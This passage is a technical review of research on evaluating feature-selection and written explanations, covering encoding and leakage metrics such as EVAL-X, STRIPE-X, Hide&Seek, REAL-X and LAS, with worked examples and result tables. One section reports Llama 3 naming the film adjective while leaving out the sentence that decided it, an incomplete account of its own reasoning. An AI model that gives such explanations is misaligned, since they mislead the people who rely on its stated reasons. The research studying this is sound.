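The definition applies to explanations of the data, where y is the true label, and to explanations of a model, where y comes from the model's predicted probabilities. It assumes that the selector receives only the input, so it does not cover an attribution map computed for the true class. Puli and colleagues leave that case to future work.

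### Position-based, prediction-based and marginal encoding

In position-based encoding, the position of the revealed input conveys the label. Suppose the selector shows one background pixel for dogs and another for cats. The pixel's value is independent of the animal, so P(dog | value) is the share of dogs in the dataset. If we also know that the selector chose the pixel it uses for dogs, the probability is 1.

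In prediction-based encoding, the selector works out the label from the whole input and then shows a feature that suggests the same label on its own. The earlier example was a review in which "terrible" described the reviewer's day. Suppose "terrible" is the fourth word in three equally common kinds of review:

- the day was terrible and the film was good
- the day was terrible and the film was not great
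- the film was terrible

If all we know is that the fourth word is "terrible", the chance of a negative review is two in three. If the selector shows "terrible" only after determining that the review is negative, the chance is 100 per cent. Hsia and colleagues' word-association scheme works this way.

In marginal encoding, the selector uses a control-flow feature to find the features that matter for an input, then shows those features but hides the control-flow feature. In the troponin example, the probability of survival given the heart scan alone differs from the probability given both the scan and an abnormal troponin result.

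Encoding can occur without a trained selector. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention model that, in the limit, predicts as well as the data allow. Its attention weights pick out the relevant input but not the control-flow input, so using the input with the highest weight as the explanation gives a marginal encoding.

### Three bits

A small example makes the scores easy to compute. Let a, b and c be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c = 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c = 0. The encoding selector shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and never shows c.

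Suppose the selector shows a = 1. Since c is 1 for half of all inputs with a = 1, the probability that the label is 1 across those inputs is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Among the inputs for which the selector shows a, c is always 1, so the probability is 0.9. The explanation encodes because these two probabilities differ.

An ideal EVAL-X evaluator uses only the value of the shown bit, so it outputs 0.7. The shown bit matches the label 90 per cent of the time, so the average log-probability is 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = −0.441. The table compares this selector with three that do not encode. The last column gives the loss of a classifier retrained on the hidden features, as in ROAR, which rates an explanation as better when this loss is higher.

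| Features shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X, log-probability | EVAL-X, accuracy | ROAR, loss after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the relevant bit | No | −0.325 | 90% | 0.693 |
| The relevant bit only | Yes | −0.441 | 90% | 0.693 |
| Always a | No | −0.611 | 70% | 0.509 |
| Always c | No | −0.693 | 50% | 0.509 |

The harm to the reader is clearest if the label always equals the relevant bit. For example, suppose a = 1 and b = 0. When c = 1, the label is 1 and the explanation reads "a = 1". When c = 0, the label is 0 and the explanation reads "b = 0". The bit shown always matches the label, but the explanation leaves out c, which determines which bit is relevant.

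### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues say a score weakly detects encoding if no encoding explanation can reach the best possible value of the score. It strongly detects encoding if every non-encoding explanation scores above every encoding one. Any score that strongly detects encoding also weakly detects it.

ROAR has neither. When the encoding selector shows a, the hidden bits are b and c. But c = 1 in all these cases, so b doesn't affect the label. The same is true with a and b swapped, and c alone does not predict the label. A classifier trained on the remaining bits can therefore only guess. Its loss is 0.693, as expected from guessing between two equally common classes, and this is the best score ROAR can give. Removing the entire input gets the same score. ROAR also ranks the encoding selector above the one that always shows a.

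Jain and colleagues designed FRESH to train its final classifier on the extracted words. Puli and colleagues instead describe it as a variant of ROAR that deletes the selected features rather than masking them, and then predicts from the rest. The verdict on FRESH still holds under the original design. In the three-bit example, a classifier trained on the extracted bits would learn that the bit it receives matches the label 90 per cent of the time. It would score −0.325, which equals the best possible score for the full input.

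EVAL-X does have the weak property if the score is the log-probability. With an ideal evaluator, the distance between an explanation's score and the best possible score is:

E[ KL( P(y | x) ‖ P(y | x_v) ) ]

The divergence is never negative, so the distance is zero only if the shown values give the same probabilities as the full input. The selector's choice is computed from the full input, so if the shown values already contain all the input's information about the label, the choice can add none and the explanation does not encode.

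The table shows why EVAL-X lacks the strong property. The encoding selector scores −0.441, higher than both selectors that always show the same single bit. Puli and colleagues prove that the encoding selector is one of the best explanations under EVAL-X when only one bit is allowed. The guarantee concerns the maximum score, which an explanation can reach by showing c together with the relevant bit, but not by showing only one bit. Such limits are common because people usually want short explanations.

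### Why the film-review schemes passed

Hsia and colleagues' encoded film reviews passed EVAL-X, and the proof says that an encoding explanation cannot be optimal. The two results are compatible.

The weak property does not cover explanations that score close to the maximum, and it does not hold for accuracy, the measure that Hsia and colleagues used. In the three-bit example, the evaluator receives a = 1, gives the label 1 a probability of 0.7 and predicts 1. It is right 90 per cent of the time, as often as if it had also received c. The marginal encoding therefore loses no accuracy and would pass Hsia and colleagues' 10-point cutoff. In simulations, Puli and colleagues found several encoding explanations that matched the best explanation on accuracy.

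The proof assumes a perfect evaluator, but Hsia and colleagues' search for words that work on the evaluator can exploit a trained evaluator's mistakes.

### Subtracting a penalty

STRIPE-X, short for strongly information-penalized evaluator, adds the missing property by measuring the encoding and charging for it. The measure, called ENCODE-METER, follows directly from the definition. It is the mutual information between the selector's choice and the label, given the shown values, averaged over the explanations that the selector produces:

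φ = E[ I(E_v ; y | x_v = a) ]

It is zero if the explanation does not encode, and positive otherwise. The score is:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − αφ

The weight α sets the price of encoding. In the three-bit example, suppose again that a = 1. Not knowing whether the selector chose a, one gives the label 1 a probability of 0.7, which leaves an uncertainty (entropy) of 0.611 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. If the selector chose a, the probability is 0.9 and the uncertainty is 0.325. If it did not, c must be 0, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.693. Both cases are equally likely, so:

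φ = 0.611 − (0.325 + 0.693) / 2 = 0.102

With α = 20, the encoding selector's score falls from −0.441 to about −2.48. The other three selectors receive no penalty and keep their EVAL-X scores, so they all now rank above it.

An explanation that does not encode has an EVAL-X score of at least −H(y), where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything. For two equally common classes, this threshold is −0.693. It holds because, without encoding, the evaluator's probabilities are correct even for someone who knows which features the selector chose. The score therefore equals −H(y) plus the information the explanation carries about the label, and that information cannot be negative.

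For an encoding explanation, EVAL-X can be at most −H(y | x), the score for the full input. Subtracting αφ brings it below −H(y) whenever:

α > I(y; x) / φ

In the three-bit example, the right side is 0.368 / 0.102, or about 3.6. A score below −H(y) is thus a sign of encoding, so an experimenter can check a single explainer without comparing it with a non-encoding one.

### No single weight is always enough

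The required weight depends on φ, and therefore on the explanation being tested. The theorem guarantees that a sufficient weight exists for any given encoding explanation, but a fixed weight can be too small to exclude weaker encodings.

A variation on the three-bit example shows that STRIPE-X can miss substantial encoding. Suppose the input also contains an irrelevant random number. The selector normally shows c and the relevant bit, but it hides c whenever the random number falls in the lowest 40 per cent of its range. The EVAL-X score is 0.6 × (−0.325) + 0.4 × (−0.441) = −0.372. The penalty φ is only about 0.011, because the selector encodes in fewer cases and its choice in those cases is a less reliable sign of c. With α = 20, STRIPE-X is about −0.595. This is above both the threshold and the −0.611 for always showing a, although the selector hides c, the control-flow feature, in 40 per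 cent of cases.

A weight of about 29 would catch this selector, and a selector that hid c less often would need a larger weight. An enormous weight would be harmless if the estimates were perfect, but when they are not, a large weight also magnifies any error in the penalty given to explanations that do not encode.

Strong detection also may not give the ranking that a user wants. It requires the useless explanation that always shows c to rank above the one that shows the relevant bit, which at least contains evidence. That order is reasonable for someone who must not be misled about which features matter, but not for someone who can read only one feature and wants the most informative one.

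### Estimating the penalty

The EVAL-X part of the score needs an evaluator trained on masked inputs. The penalty needs a second model, which predicts the selector's choice from the shown values, sometimes with the label and sometimes without it. If knowing the label changes the prediction, the choice and the label are related. Puli and colleagues use this form of the penalty:

φ = E[ KL( P(E_v | x_v, y) ‖ P(E_v | x_v) ) ]

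The procedure for one explainer is as follows:

1. Run the explainer on the data and record the mask it chooses for each input.
2. Train the evaluator to predict y from the shown values.
3. Train the second model to predict the chosen mask from the shown values and y, replacing y with a blank in some of the examples.
4. For each test explanation, draw labels from the evaluator, compute the divergence for each, and average.

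In the three-bit example with a = 1, the selector chooses a for 50 per cent of inputs. It chooses a for 64 per cent of inputs with label 1 and 17 per cent of inputs with label 0. The divergences from 50 per cent are 0.041 and 0.243. Their average, weighted by the label probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, is 0.102, as before.

The second model must be retrained for each explainer. To avoid this, one can use a generative model to fill in the hidden features, run the explainer on the completed inputs and check how often it chooses the same mask. This method depends on realistic completions.

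Using separate models for the EVAL-X score and the penalty sometimes helps, because one may not share the other's faults. For example, the faulty evaluator that predicts a class with certainty from noise features gives a perfect EVAL-X score of 0 to a selector that shows the noise feature matching the label. If the two classes are equally common and the second model is accurate, the penalty is still 0.693, and STRIPE-X with α = 20 is about −13.9.

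### Dogs, cats and colours

Puli and colleagues tested the scores on their four-patch images. The label is the animal in the upper picture if the upper colour patch is blue, and the animal in the lower picture if it is red. They compared five hand-built explainers. Four show a single patch, and the optimal one shows the colour and the relevant animal. The weight was 20, and higher is better in every column.

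| Explainer | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position-based | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

The three scores rank the explainers as the theory predicts. ROAR gives two encoding explainers the same score as the optimal one. EVAL-X puts the optimal explainer first but ranks the same two encoders above the constant explainer. STRIPE-X places all three encoders below the threshold of −0.69.

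The scores themselves are inaccurate. The colour and the relevant animal fully determine the label, so a perfect evaluator would give the optimal explainer a score of about 0 instead of −0.34. The penalty is even less accurate. If both colours and both animals are equally common, the true value of φ for the marginal explainer is 0.216, but the scores in the table imply an estimate of (0.87 − 0.41) / 20 = 0.023, roughly a tenth of that.

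With such a low estimate, the result depends on the weight. At any weight below about 12, the marginal explainer would have passed the threshold. A very large weight would wrongly reject the optimal explainer. Its penalty should be zero but was estimated at about 0.002, so a weight of 300 would push it below the threshold too. Puli and colleagues used 20 in all their experiments and report that it separated the explainers they knew to encode from those they knew did not. An experimenter who doesn't already know whether an explainer encodes can't check the weight this way.

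### REAL-X under a size limit

REAL-X always left the colour out of its explanations of these images when limited to one patch, as the marginal explainer does. Puli and colleagues also ran it on two simulated datasets. One was the three-bit example with two noise bits added, and the other used continuous values in place of most of the bits. When limited to one feature, REAL-X matched the marginal encoding on at least 80 per cent of inputs. It scored below the STRIPE-X threshold in all these tests.

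Poor training cannot explain the simulated results, because the experimenters did not train a selector network. They computed the highest-scoring feature directly for each input, after rounding the continuous values. The encoding therefore maximizes the REAL-X objective under that limit, as the EVAL-X column of the three-bit table suggests. In that example, a and b score equally when they have the same value, which may be why the match was below 100 per cent.

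This seems to conflict with *Hide&Seek*, which lists REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage and found that it identified the control-flow feature perfectly on three artificial datasets. The results differ because those tests penalized REAL-X for each feature it showed but did not limit the number of features. A small enough penalty lets the selector show the control-flow feature as well, as in the troponin example, but a limit of one feature does not.

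### Llama 3 and the missing sentence

Language models can also act as selectors by quoting the words that supposedly decided their answer. Puli and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 on 10,000 artificial reviews. In each, the writer described their day with one adjective and the film with another, then ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The ending is a control-flow feature because it determines which adjective applies to the film.

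One review called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow", and ended with "that is it". Llama 3 gave "hollow" as its explanation. When the review ended instead with an instruction to reverse the adjectives, Llama 3 gave "resplendent". The final sentence had evidently affected the choice of word, but the explanation did not include that sentence. In more than 70 per cent of the reviews, Llama 3 named the adjective that applied to the film and left out the final sentence.

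To compute the scores, the experimenters kept the 8,136 reviews with the five most common masks and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older language model, for both estimates. EVAL-X was −0.497 and φ was 0.114, so STRIPE-X was −2.78. This verdict hardly depends on the weight α, unlike the one on the marginal image explainer, because any α above about 1.7 would have put the score below −0.69.

It is less clear what the test shows about Llama 3's ability to report its reasons. Puli and colleagues say the encoding occurred despite a prompt designed to prevent it. They did ask for all the words the model had looked at, but in the sentence before, they asked for as few words as possible. A model that follows the request for brevity will tend to drop the control sentence, much as REAL-X drops the colour. Removing that request would show whether the model still omits the sentence.

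### Long masks and written explanations

The Llama 3 test was restricted to five masks, which suggests a practical limit. The second model learns how the choice of mask relates to the label, so it needs masks that recur. This is manageable with five masks or four image patches, but a selector that shows ten words from a long film review will rarely choose the same ten positions twice. The generative alternative has a similar difficulty, because the explainer would almost never choose the same positions in a completed review. Puli and colleagues did not apply STRIPE-X to Hsia and colleagues' film reviews, where the problem would have arisen.

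The definition also covers only explanations made of parts of the input, and these cannot always convey the reasoning. Puli and colleagues give the example of a question about who won a ski halfpipe event three years after her debut in 2021. Highlighting "3 years after her debut in 2021" does not reveal the steps that lead to the answer. A written explanation could state that the year is 2024 and name that year's winner. Written explanations can also encode, but they have no mask, so E_v has no obvious counterpart for them.

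*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers and a new co-author, covers written explanations. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether an explanation is sufficient, meaning that inputs compatible with it lead to the same output. For selected features, the compatible inputs are those with the same values in the same places. For a written explanation, someone has to decide which inputs are compatible. Nguyen and colleagues prove that unless the explanation already fixes the model's output, it can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. In the three-bit example, "a = 1" tells the reader all there is to know about the label if c is always 1, but not if c varies.

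Nguyen and colleagues solve this by having the language model supply the inputs. The model answers a question and explains its answer. It is then given the explanation, writes alternative inputs that would fit it, and answers those too. The score, SCSuff, compares the new answers with the original one. The explanations were insufficient even in this setting, which the researchers consider favourable to the model, and larger or more capable models did no better.

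SCSuff can detect an explanation that leaves out something decisive, as Llama 3's did, but it isn't designed to detect one that merely repeats the answer. If the explanation of a negative rating is "the review is negative", the model will presumably write other negative reviews and rate them negative too, so the explanation would pass.

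## Hide&Seek and the use of random values for hidden features

STRIPE-X checks for encoding after a selector is trained. REAL-X is meant to prevent encoding during training, but its separately trained predictor has to handle every possible mask. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps return to training the selector and predictor together, but they replace each hidden feature with a random value instead of a fixed one such as zero.

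### How a zero comes to mean "warm"

Ellinson and colleagues give the example of a café. Below 20°C, its profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate. At 20°C or above, it depends on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. Temperature is a control-flow feature that matters every day, so a good explanation always shows it.

Suppose the selector hides the temperature on warm days only, and the predictor receives a 0 in its place. A real reading of exactly 0 is rare, so the predictor can learn that 0 means "20°C or above". It does not need the exact temperature, so its predictions stay just as good, and each warm day's explanation has one feature fewer. If λ is the penalty per shown feature, then:

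loss with the code = loss without it − λ × P(warm day)

Training therefore favours the code for any positive λ. The same method works if temperature affects the outcome directly, for example if the café sells ice cream only at 25°C or above. The earlier lemma by Jethani and colleagues does not cover that case because it assumes each branch uses a different set of features.

The selector could instead hide the temperature on cold days, and it shows the fewest features by hiding it on whichever kind of day is more common. If 70 per cent of days are cold, this encoding leaves temperature out of 70 per cent of explanations. In the artificial datasets that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X share, the sign of the control-flow feature determines which formula applies. Both signs are equally likely, so the encoding hides the feature for 50 per cent of inputs.

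The actual rate may differ from this 50 per cent, because training may never find the code, and other codes may hide the feature more often. In the café example, a visible figure for hot chocolate reveals that the day was cold, so a selector could hide the temperature every day.

### Blending real and random values

Hide&Seek consists of two small networks, a selector called Hide and a predictor called Seek. For each feature j, Hide outputs a number mⱼ between 0 and 1. Seek then receives a blend of the real value xⱼ and a random value x̂ⱼ:

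zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ

If the real temperature is 28°C, the random value is 12°C and m is 0.75, Seek receives 0.75 × 28 + 0.25 × 12 = 24°C. If m is 0, it receives 12°C. The random value comes from another row of the training data, so a hidden temperature looks like the temperature on another day, and no single value can stand for "warm".

Blending also makes training easier because a small change in m makes a small change in the prediction, so ordinary gradient training can adjust m. If each feature were either fully shown or fully hidden, there would be no gradient to use.

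After training, a feature counts as shown if m is above 0.5. This cutoff can understate what the predictor uses. For example, a feature with m = 0.4 for every input counts as hidden, but its blended value still has a correlation of about 0.55 with the real value.

The penalty on shown features grows during training. With d features and T rounds of training, the loss in round t is:

loss = prediction error + (λₜ / d) Σ mⱼ, where λₜ = (t / T)² λ_max

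In the main experiments, T was 500 and λ_max was 0.3, so the weight λₜ was only 0.012 in round 100 and 0.075 in round 250. A strong penalty early in training can make the selector discard features before the predictor has learned to use them. When the weight grew linearly instead, the share of relevant features that Hide&Seek found fell from 97.7 to 78.4 per cent.

### Marginal and conditional draws

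The random values can come from a marginal or a conditional draw. A marginal draw takes each hidden feature from its own overall distribution, regardless of the shown features. A conditional draw takes the hidden features from their distribution among inputs with the same shown values.

Suppose the café sold 200 iced coffees and the selector hides the temperature. A marginal draw might replace it with 3°C, which is unlikely for a day with those sales. A predictor that has learned how temperature and sales are related could detect that 3°C is a replacement, which would give it information about the mask. A conditional draw would supply a plausible warm temperature.

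Hide&Seek replaces hidden features with draws from their marginal distributions because conditional distributions are hard to model. Ellinson and colleagues argue that a predictor would have to learn the joint distribution of the features before it could exploit the mismatch between the drawn values and the other features, which is much harder than learning that a zero marks a hidden feature. They also tried knockoffs, artificial copies of the features designed to preserve their correlations. Knockoffs did no better, and on one dataset the share of relevant features found fell from 98 to 89 per cent.

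### Finding the control-flow feature

Ellinson and colleagues ran each method 20 times on each of the three artificial datasets with a control-flow feature. The run times below cover training on 10,000 inputs and explaining another 10,000.

| Method | Control-flow feature found (median) | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 100% | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| L2X | about 58% | 3 seconds |
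| INVASE | about 51% | 1 hour 19 minutes |

The control-flow feature was almost the only relevant feature that INVASE missed. INVASE found between 83 and 90 per cent of all relevant features, and adding the control-flow feature by hand wherever it was missing raised this to at least 99.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the fault is specific to that feature. However, the match with the 50 per cent bound may be partly luck, because INVASE's rate varied from 6 to 84 per cent in a later series of single runs with different levels of correlation.

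L2X's 58 per cent is weaker evidence about leakage. L2X had to select five features, which left room for the control-flow feature, and it found only about half of the relevant features overall, so it may simply have selected poorly.

The run times also depend on network size and training length. INVASE had about 100,000 parameters and trained for 10,000 rounds, while Hide&Seek had about 3,000 parameters and trained for 500.

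### Correlated features and credit records

Marginal draws should be easiest to exploit when features are strongly correlated. Ellinson and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same correlation between every pair of features, from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Hide&Seek still found the control-flow feature at least 99.4 per cent of the time, averaged over the three datasets. The result is encouraging, but each setting was run only once and the predictor was very small. A larger network might learn to detect the mismatched values.

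A harder test used the records of 30,000 credit-card customers. The features were real, including bills and payments from consecutive months, but the labels came from the same formulas as before, so it was known which features mattered. In three of the six settings, the customer's age decided which formula applied. The table gives the median F1 against the features that mattered.

| Features that determine the label | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
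|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| 3–6 | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| 7–10 | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| Age, then 1–2 or 3–6 | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Age, then 1–2 or 7–10 | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Age, then 3–6 or 7–10 | 71 | 62 | 52 |

Hide&Seek led in all three settings with a control-flow feature, but between 28 and 39 per cent of the features it showed there were irrelevant. Its weakest result was in the second row, where it found only 67 per cent of the relevant features and INVASE found them all. Features 3 to 6 are bills from four consecutive months, so one bill can largely replace another. These scores cover all features together, so they do not measure how often each method found age.

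Adding irrelevant features to the artificial datasets, for a total of 100 features instead of 11, also lowered Hide&Seek's F1 to between 66 and 77 in the three settings with a control-flow feature. INVASE did better in one of these settings, scoring 84 against Hide&Seek's 70. Averaging the masks of ten Hide&Seek models raised the scores to between 73 and 79.

### What the no-leakage guarantee assumes

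*Hide&Seek* also contains a theoretical argument that leakage is impossible under ideal conditions. If the filled-in inputs have the same distribution as real inputs, the predictor cannot tell them apart, and so it supposedly cannot learn anything from the mask. The argument splits the probability of a filled-in input into two parts:

p(filled-in input) = p(shown values) × p(redrawn values | shown values)

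If the second factor matches the real data, the product does too. This requires three things:

- The mask shows or hides each feature completely, with no blending.
- The redrawn values come from the true conditional distribution.
- The set of shown features does not depend on the input.

The method meets neither of the first two conditions, as Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge. They do not state the third, but the first factor in the formula relies on it. A selector that explains individual inputs breaks this third condition by design. Ellinson and colleagues notice the problem when they discuss knockoffs, whose guarantee fails because the selector looks at the data to choose features, but they do not apply the point to their own argument.

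A single fair bit is enough to show the effect. Suppose the selector shows the bit when it is 1 and hides it when it is 0, and a fresh coin flip replaces the hidden bit. The predictor then receives a 1 in 75 per cent of cases instead of 50, even though the coin flip has the same distribution as the original bit.

### A code that survives perfect redrawing

In that case the filled-in data at least look different from the real data. The following counterexample, which is original to this reference, shows that a code can remain even when the two look the same.

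Let a, c and d be independent fair bits. The label is c XOR d, which is 1 if c and d differ and 0 otherwise, so a is independent of the label. The selector computes the label from c and d, shows a if a equals the label, and otherwise shows nothing. Fresh random bits replace all hidden bits. Because the bits are independent, marginal and conditional draws have the same distribution.

In half of all cases, *a* equals the label, and the predictor receives *a* as its first bit. In the other half, it receives a coin flip, which matches the label half the time. Overall, the first bit matches the label in 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 per cent of cases.

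The filled-in inputs still consist of three independent fair bits, exactly like the real ones. The predictor cannot tell whether the first bit of a given input is real or redrawn, but it learns in training that this bit usually matches the label. The relationship between the inputs and the label has changed, and the guarantee covers only the distribution of the inputs, which is the same as before.

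This is encoding as Puli and colleagues define it, because the value of a alone leaves the label's probability at 50 per cent, while the value and the selector's choice together determine the label. It is also what Oosterhuis and colleagues call feature leakage, in which the mask reveals the values of hidden features. Anyone who knows the rule and sees a = 1 can conclude that c and d differ. Conditional redrawing would work as intended under Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition that a mask may depend only on the values it shows, but a selector that meets this condition does not leak in the first place.

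Minimising the training loss would not favour this code, whatever the penalty p for showing one bit, because at least one of two alternatives always has a lower loss. The code's loss is 0.562 from prediction error plus 0.5p, because it shows a bit half the time. Showing c and d predicts perfectly and has a loss of 2p, and showing nothing has a loss of 0.693.

A similar code can also reduce the total loss in the three-bit example from the previous section, in which c decides whether the label follows a or b, with 90 per cent reliability. Suppose the selector shows a only when a equals the bit that the label follows. It shows a 75 per cent of the time, and the first bit the predictor receives matches the label 80 per cent of the time. With a penalty of p per shown feature, the total loss is 0.500 + 0.75p, compared with 0.325 + 2p for showing c and the relevant bit. The code has the lower loss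 of the two when p is above about 0.14, and it beats showing nothing when p is below about 0.26. In the main artificial experiments, the final penalty for a fully shown feature was only 0.3 / 11 = 0.027. Such a low penalty, along with the random replacement, may have helped Hide&Seek find the control-flow feature so reliably.

### Two verdicts on REAL-X

*Hide&Seek* lists REAL-X as a method that avoids information leakage, while Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X produces encoding explanations when it is allowed to show only one feature. These claims can both be right because they concern different things.

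In *Hide&Seek*, leakage means that the predictor exploits the pattern of hidden features. REAL-X's predictor cannot do this, because it learns from masks chosen by coin flips. It would also not use the XOR code above, since *a* matches the label only half the time when it is shown at random.

Puli and colleagues define encoding by what the selector's choice reveals, whether or not the predictor uses it. When REAL-X shows only *a* in the three-bit example, its predictor does not exploit that choice, but the explanation still hides *c*, the bit that made *a* relevant.

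A high enough penalty can have the same effect as a limit. In the three-bit example, as in the troponin example, an ideal REAL-X selector drops the control-flow feature once the penalty per feature exceeds about 0.12, and it selects no features above about 0.25. REAL-X's perfect rate of selecting the control-flow feature therefore holds for the penalties the experimenters chose, and a user who raises the penalty to get shorter explanations may lose that feature.

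## Leakage-adjusted simulatability for written explanations

A selector can only show or hide parts of the input, but an explainer that writes free text can state the answer. Hase and colleagues proposed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to correct for this. LAS averages the simulator's accuracy gain separately for explanations that reveal the output and those that do not, then weights the two averages equally.

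Earlier researchers had mostly scored written explanations with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human-written explanation. Hase and colleagues point out that this can reward the wrong explanation when the model makes a mistake. If the correct answer is A and the model chooses B, an explanation that defends A gets the higher BLEU score, even though it does not explain why the model chose B.

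### Three predictions for each explanation

The simulator is T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters. It learns to predict the output of the model under study. For each test case, it makes three predictions:

- from the input alone, which shows how easy the output is to guess without help
- from the explanation alone, which shows whether the explanation gives the output away
- from both together

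A single simulator network makes all three predictions, so some of its training examples leave out the explanation or the input. Without such examples, the simulator relied too heavily on explanations and did poorly when it had only the input. That would have made the explanations look more useful than they were.

An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator predicts the output correctly from the explanation alone. In one example, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. A model explained its answer with "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". This leaks because a reader can pick the answer from the explanation without seeing the question.

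For each explanation, let d be 1 if the simulator is right only with the explanation, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 if the explanation makes no difference. Then:

LAS₁ = average of d over the leaking explanations

LAS₀ = average of d over the non-leaking explanations

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Hase and colleagues justify the grouping with a causal argument. The simulator's success depends on the input, the content of the explanation and whether the explanation leaks. Averaging within each group is meant to hold leakage constant and isolate the effect of the content. The two groups have equal weight so that the larger one does not dominate.

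The leaking group is usually much larger than the non-leaking group. It contains about 97 per cent of human explanations on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and 85 per cent on CommonsenseQA. Hase and colleagues do not regard leaking as a defect in itself, so LAS does not penalize it.

### A worked example

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak. The table shows how many outputs the simulator predicts correctly.

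| Group | Explanations | Correct from input alone | Correct with explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 72 | 90 | +20 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 5 | 4 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 77 | 94 | +17 points |

The unadjusted gain in accuracy is 17 points, but LAS is (20 − 10) / 2 = 5 points. LAS is lower because the ten non-leaking explanations did slightly more harm than good and make up half of the score.

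### Four ways to produce an explanation

The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The version of CommonsenseQA in these experiments has three answer choices per question. People have written explanations for both datasets, and the explainers learn to write by imitating those explanations.

Hase and colleagues compared four designs, which differ in two respects. Reasoning models (RE) write the explanation from the input alone, while rationalizing models (RA) are also given the answer they are explaining. Serial-task models (ST) pass the explanation to a second model that chooses the answer. Multi-task models (MT) use a single model that learns both to answer and to explain, and the answer does not depend on the explanation.

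- **ST-RE** writes one explanation from the input, and the second model answers using both.
- **ST-RA** writes an explanation in favour of every possible answer. The second model compares them and chooses an answer, and the explanation for that answer becomes the final one.
- **MT-RE** answers the question and separately writes an explanation from the input.
- **MT-RA** answers the question and then writes an explanation for the answer it gave.

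The table gives LAS in percentage points, with the margin of its 95 per cent confidence interval, and the simulator's accuracy when it is given both the input and the explanation.

| Explanations | SNLI: LAS | SNLI: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: LAS | CommonsenseQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36 | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 90.11 |
| ST-RA | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84 | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 88.53 |
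| MT-RA | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97 | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 92.31 |
| ST-RE | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 82.21 |
| MT-RE | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72 | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 81.05 |

LAS and accuracy rank the methods very differently. On CommonsenseQA, MT-RA's explanations led to the most accurate predictions but had a negative LAS. ST-RA's LAS scores were close to those of human explanations on both datasets. Hase and colleagues note that this similarity concerns only the effect on the simulator and does not mean that the explanations match human ones in every respect.

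The reasoning models scored lower for different reasons. MT-RE's non-leaking explanations often misled the simulator. ST-RE's explanations tended to leak when the simulator could already predict the output from the input, which left little room for improvement.

The scores also depend on details unrelated to the explanations. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything with two other random seeds, MT-RE's score on SNLI rose from −15.83 to −5.55 with one and −4.66 with the other. When they replaced T5 with RoBERTa-Large, another language model, the score for human explanations on SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09. ST-RA still had the highest average, but with a margin of error of ±9.68 points.

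### A game that rewards help and penalizes leaks

Hase and colleagues also trained explainers to help the simulator without giving the answer away. They set this up as a cooperative game between the simulator and a multi-task model, either MT-RE or MT-RA. The simulator learns to predict the model's output, and the model learns to write explanations that make this easier. To discourage bare restatements, the objective subtracts a penalty when the explanation alone reveals the output. If ŷ is the output, x the input and e the explanation, the model tries to maximize:

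α ln p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) ln p(ŷ | e)

The first term rewards an explanation that helps predict the model's output when combined with the input, and the second penalizes one that predicts the output by itself. The model also continues to learn from the correct labels and human explanations, which keeps its text readable.

On CommonsenseQA, α was 0.8 in the main version of the game. An explanation that only restates the answer makes both probabilities close to 1, so it scores about 0. A better explanation might leave the simulator split evenly among three answers when it stands alone, but make the simulator certain once it also sees the question. That scores 0.2 × ln 3 = 0.22. If it brings the simulator to only 70 per cent confidence, though, it scores 0.8 × ln 0.7 + 0.22 = −0.07, which is lower than the restatement's score.

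By this calculation, an explanation that reveals nothing on its own scores higher than a restatement only if it brings the simulator to about 76 per cent confidence. On SNLI, where α was 0.9, the threshold is about 89 per cent. Hase and colleagues chose these values of α because they gave the best LAS, so their selection method favoured a weak penalty.

Training is also difficult because the model generates text by choosing one word at a time, and gradients cannot ordinarily be computed through such choices. The main version therefore treats each choice as a blend of possible words when it computes the gradients. The table compares LAS before and after this training.

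| Model | SNLI: ordinary training | SNLI: game | CommonsenseQA: ordinary training | CommonsenseQA: game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-RE | −15.83 | −10.08 | −7.07 | −6.32 |
| MT-RA | 4.34 | 3.03 | −1.31 | 3.08 |

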